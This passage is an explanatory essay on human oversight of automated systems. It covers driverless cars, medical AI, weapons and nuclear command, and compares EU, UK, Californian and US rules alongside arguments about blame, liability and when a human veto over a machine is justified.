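The obvious remedy is practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift or, if that was impractical, train on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She therefore wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies.

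The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers how doctors should maintain their competence as well as acquire it. But doing some examinations without AI may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If lost skill was the cause, doctors may need feedback on what they miss as well as regular work without AI.

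After the Tempe crash, Uber tried to keep its operators attentive. It put a second operator back in each test car and installed a camera system that alerts that operator when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. A camera can detect where people are looking but not whether they are thinking about what they see. Bainbridge made the same point about requiring operators to keep a written log to stay alert, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Uber also left Volvo's automatic braking switched on, which may have been the most useful change because it does not depend on anyone's attention.

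A longer warning helps only if the system can predict that it will need help. A car can alert its driver 30 seconds before it reaches the end of its mapped area, but it cannot warn them about a motorcyclist it has failed to detect. For failures the system does not detect, the realistic choices are a second automatic system that works independently of the first, or a speed low enough that a mistake does little harm.

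The last remedy is to ask people for advice instead of handing them control. If a driverless car stops in a safe place and sends a question to a remote assistant, the assistant does not need to have been watching or to have quick reflexes. But the car needs a safe place to stop, because at 50 km/h it would travel about 140 metres in the ten seconds an assistant might take to understand the scene. An assistant with time to think can still give a wrong answer, as the agent who misread the school bus in Austin did.

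## Who may decide, and who answers for the result?

Several people contributed to the school bus mistake in Austin. A remote agent gave the wrong answer, engineers had designed the car to accept it, and managers had put the car into service under laws that Texas politicians had passed. Better prediction would make such mistakes rarer, but it would not settle which of these people should answer for the mistakes that remain, or who had the right to accept the risk on the children's behalf. Lawmakers have answered these questions differently.

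### A person who can override the machine

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring someone to watch the machine. Its rule on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that triages emergency patients. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

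- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 14 therefore calls for human oversight while the system is in use, but it does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

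Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch. The dermatology physicians described earlier had most of these abilities, yet they avoided only 34% of the AI's errors.

The duty does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

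Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to driverless cars, because the Act mostly leaves some products, including cars and aircraft, to their own safety laws. Under the European Commission's *Article 109*, officials who write technical rules for vehicles only have to take the high-risk requirements "into account". The 2026 changes moved machinery into the same group, although the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

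### A car that needs no supervisor

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* classes a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, so a car that needs an attentive supervisor does not qualify.

British ministers must publish safety principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on those principles, proposes setting the standard at that level and no higher. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard measurably, and that demanding one would delay cars that could save lives. It also decided against a numerical target, because for some years Britain will have too little driverless traffic to test one. When an earlier government proposed the careful-and-competent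 standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could reach this one.

The department cites Waymo's crash record, but this is weaker evidence for this standard because it compares Waymo's cars with average drivers rather than careful ones.

The Act divides responsibility between organisations and the person in the car. An "authorised self-driving entity", which would often be the manufacturer or software developer, must make sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. If no one on board is ready to drive, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Using a vehicle this way without a licensed operator will be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

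A person who sits ready to take over is a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, the state generally cannot prosecute them for how it drives, though it can still prosecute them for being drunk. This immunity normally ends if the car signals them to take over and they miss the deadline. The slowest driver in the simulator study of takeovers needed 25.7 seconds. If a car allowed ten seconds, that driver would be answerable for its driving for almost 16 seconds before taking control.

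Parliament anticipated some of this problem. The deadline must give the person long enough to prepare, and the car must cope safely if they do not respond. If the car fails to cope safely and an offence results, the person keeps their immunity. They also keep it if they take over and cannot prevent an offence that the car has already set in motion, provided they drive as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

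Under the Act, most human judgement comes before deployment, when ministers set the standard and authorise vehicles, and in later review. Ministers must report on the fleet every year and can suspend an authorisation after a single traffic offence. These provisions were not in force in June 2026. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives a target of the second half of 2027 for the detailed regulations.

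### Remote staff and emergency officials

California already has driverless taxis in daily service. Regulations that the state adopted in April 2026 require companies to train their remote assistants, who need a valid driving licence but can hold a foreign one. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that these assistants must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency workers, but the rules do not require them to watch the road.

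They also give people outside the company some authority over its cars. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes how emergency officials can electronically close an area, after which a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Companies must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. City officials had good reason to want the cars off the streets but no quick way to remove them, and the mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive.

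Before a company can offer rides to the public, it must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. These distances are too short to measure safety by counting crashes. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Officials therefore have to judge the company's safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

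Officials continue to review driverless cars after they enter service. Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence. Regulators have the stronger power to restrict where and how a company's cars operate, and the Associated Press report on Waymo's freeway ban shows that they will remove cars from some roads altogether. A separate state law, described in IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes.

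### Weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A commander can therefore exercise that judgement earlier, when deciding whether and where to activate the weapon and against what kind of target. This is compatible with the account of meaningful human control in which people can answer for something they set in motion earlier.

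Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or prompt its operator for further instructions. The directive does not define "appropriate", and American diplomats have argued in UN talks that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is reasonable for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, where a person may have no time to approve each shot. But it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a commander exercised too little judgement.

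The two governments with the most advanced AI have endorsed a stricter principle for nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. Their statement is a political commitment, with no definitions or inspections.

A rule that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons does not cover the warning that might prompt the decision. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. If no one had questioned such a warning and a president had only a few minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but with little to base it on except the machine's prediction.

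The table compares the five rules.

| Rule | Where it mainly places people | Must a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14 | Run time | Generally no, but an overseer can override or stop the system |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Design time and review | No, but an operator must respond to problems |
| California's rules | Design time, run time and review | No, but remote staff must be able to stop a car |
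| US Directive 3000.09 | Design time, and run time when a commander activates the weapon | No |
| US–China statement | Run time | Yes, for any use of nuclear weapons |

### The person who takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and found that most people cannot do the checking the policies expect. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency can answer doubts about its algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say.

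Green was writing about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, but his criticism also applies to safety-critical tasks. Suppose a hospital's triage software misses 100 of every 1,000 urgent patients, and the nurse who oversees it catches 34 of those 100, the same proportion as the dermatology physicians. The hospital can truthfully describe the software as supervised, although the nurse and the software together still miss 66 of every 1,000 urgent patients.

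He would require agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, and then get public approval. This would move much of the human judgement from when the algorithm is running to when it is being designed.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the overseer nearest to an accident can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which a valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water. Many people blamed operator error, although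 the panel had misled the operators.

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault for looking away from the road. But she had little influence over the decisions to limit the car's emergency braking and to send her out alone, and the people who made those decisions faced no charges.

### Better oversight, or liability for the company

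One reply to Green and Elish is to design the oversight better and measure whether it works. At airports, software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many weapons they find. A hospital could similarly add invented patients with known errors to a nurse's training cases. If the nurse caught 60 of 100 errors, the nurse's true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, and the hospital could decide whether that was good enough.

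This measures only how well people catch the kinds of error that someone thought to invent. It also can't help when there are only a few seconds to act, as with the car at the kerb.

The other response is to have no human supervisor and make the company liable. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate victims when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever is liable, such as the manufacturer. Victims do not have to prove that a particular person was careless, and no low-paid supervisor has to take the blame.

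Liability alone may still give a company an incentive to leave a fault unrepaired. Suppose a fault will kill three people, the company expects to pay £2 million for each death, and a repair would cost £20 million. Paying compensation is then £14 million cheaper than repairing the fault. Someone outside the company therefore needs the power to take the cars off the road, and the 2024 Act lets ministers do this by suspending an authorisation. With that power in place, company liability is the better default for driving. Tested oversight is more promising in medicine, where there is often time to check.

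### A veto over a better decision-maker

Suppose a machine decides better than people by standards that everyone affected has agreed on, including accuracy, how bad each kind of error is, and how to share risk fairly. In that case, it is not obvious that a person should still be able to overrule the machine.

The argument against a human veto is that it would cause avoidable deaths. In a hypothetical case, a machine makes a million life-and-death decisions and gets 100 of them wrong, and each wrong decision kills one person. A supervisor catches half of these errors but also reverses one correct decision in 5,000. The supervisor saves 50 people and kills about 200, so total deaths rise from 100 to about 250, and anyone who defends the veto has to justify the additional 150 deaths to the families.

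Delay can lead to deaths in the same way. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled this for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars on the road when they were only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

Someone should be able to explain a death and answer for it, and defenders of a human veto can cite this as a reason to keep one. But a supervisor who makes the results worse is a poor choice for that role, and is likely to end up in Elish's "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over. The people who chose the system, tested it and kept it running are better placed to answer for it. To do so, they need the power to change or withdraw the system, which is different from a veto over each decision.

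Consent is a stronger argument, but only for some decisions. A competent adult can refuse an operation even if a machine correctly predicts that it would add ten years to their life. They have this right because it is their body, so better predictions cannot remove it. The patient's right to refuse does not give a similar right to a doctor who merely disagrees with the machine.

Pedestrians cannot consent individually to every car that passes them, so they can consent only collectively, through elected governments. A government has to consider who bears the risk as well as the total risk. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city over some period, and driverless cars would kill 40, including 15 who would have survived with human drivers. The driverless cars would save 75 people and kill 15 others. If those 15 were mostly cyclists, cyclists could reasonably object even though total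 deaths would fall by 60. Under the British department's draft principles, cars should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users.

The people a weapon kills have not consented to the decision, whether a machine or a soldier makes it. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over human beings. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who can be frightened or angry. If Arkin is right, refusing to use such robots would lead to more civilian deaths. Heyns's objection would still apply, because it concerns what people owe to those they kill, but its supporters would have to accept those deaths.

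A veto is most valuable when an action cannot be undone and waiting does little harm. In the example of the million decisions, suppose that the supervisor can only delay an action and that delay is harmless. With the same error rates, the supervisor then reduces deaths from 100 to 50, because the 200 mistaken vetoes only cause delays. An amputation can often wait a day for a second opinion, but antibiotics for sepsis can't. Launching nuclear weapons is the clearest case for a human veto, since nobody can recall a missile after launch. Even there, waiting has a downside if leaders fear that an attack will destroy their own weapons first, so the veto is safer for a country whose weapons could survive an attack.

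Supervisors have no general right to overrule a machine that decides better than they do. But patients keep a veto over their own treatment, and a human veto makes sense before an irreversible action that can safely wait. Public authorities also need to be able to withdraw a system, because the agreed standards may change or prove incomplete.

That last power requires more than a law. If a hospital dismissed all its radiologists because software read scans better, a regulator who later found a fault could not suspend the software without leaving patients undiagnosed. To avoid this, the hospital would have to keep some radiologists who still read scans regularly, or pay another hospital to be ready to read its scans.
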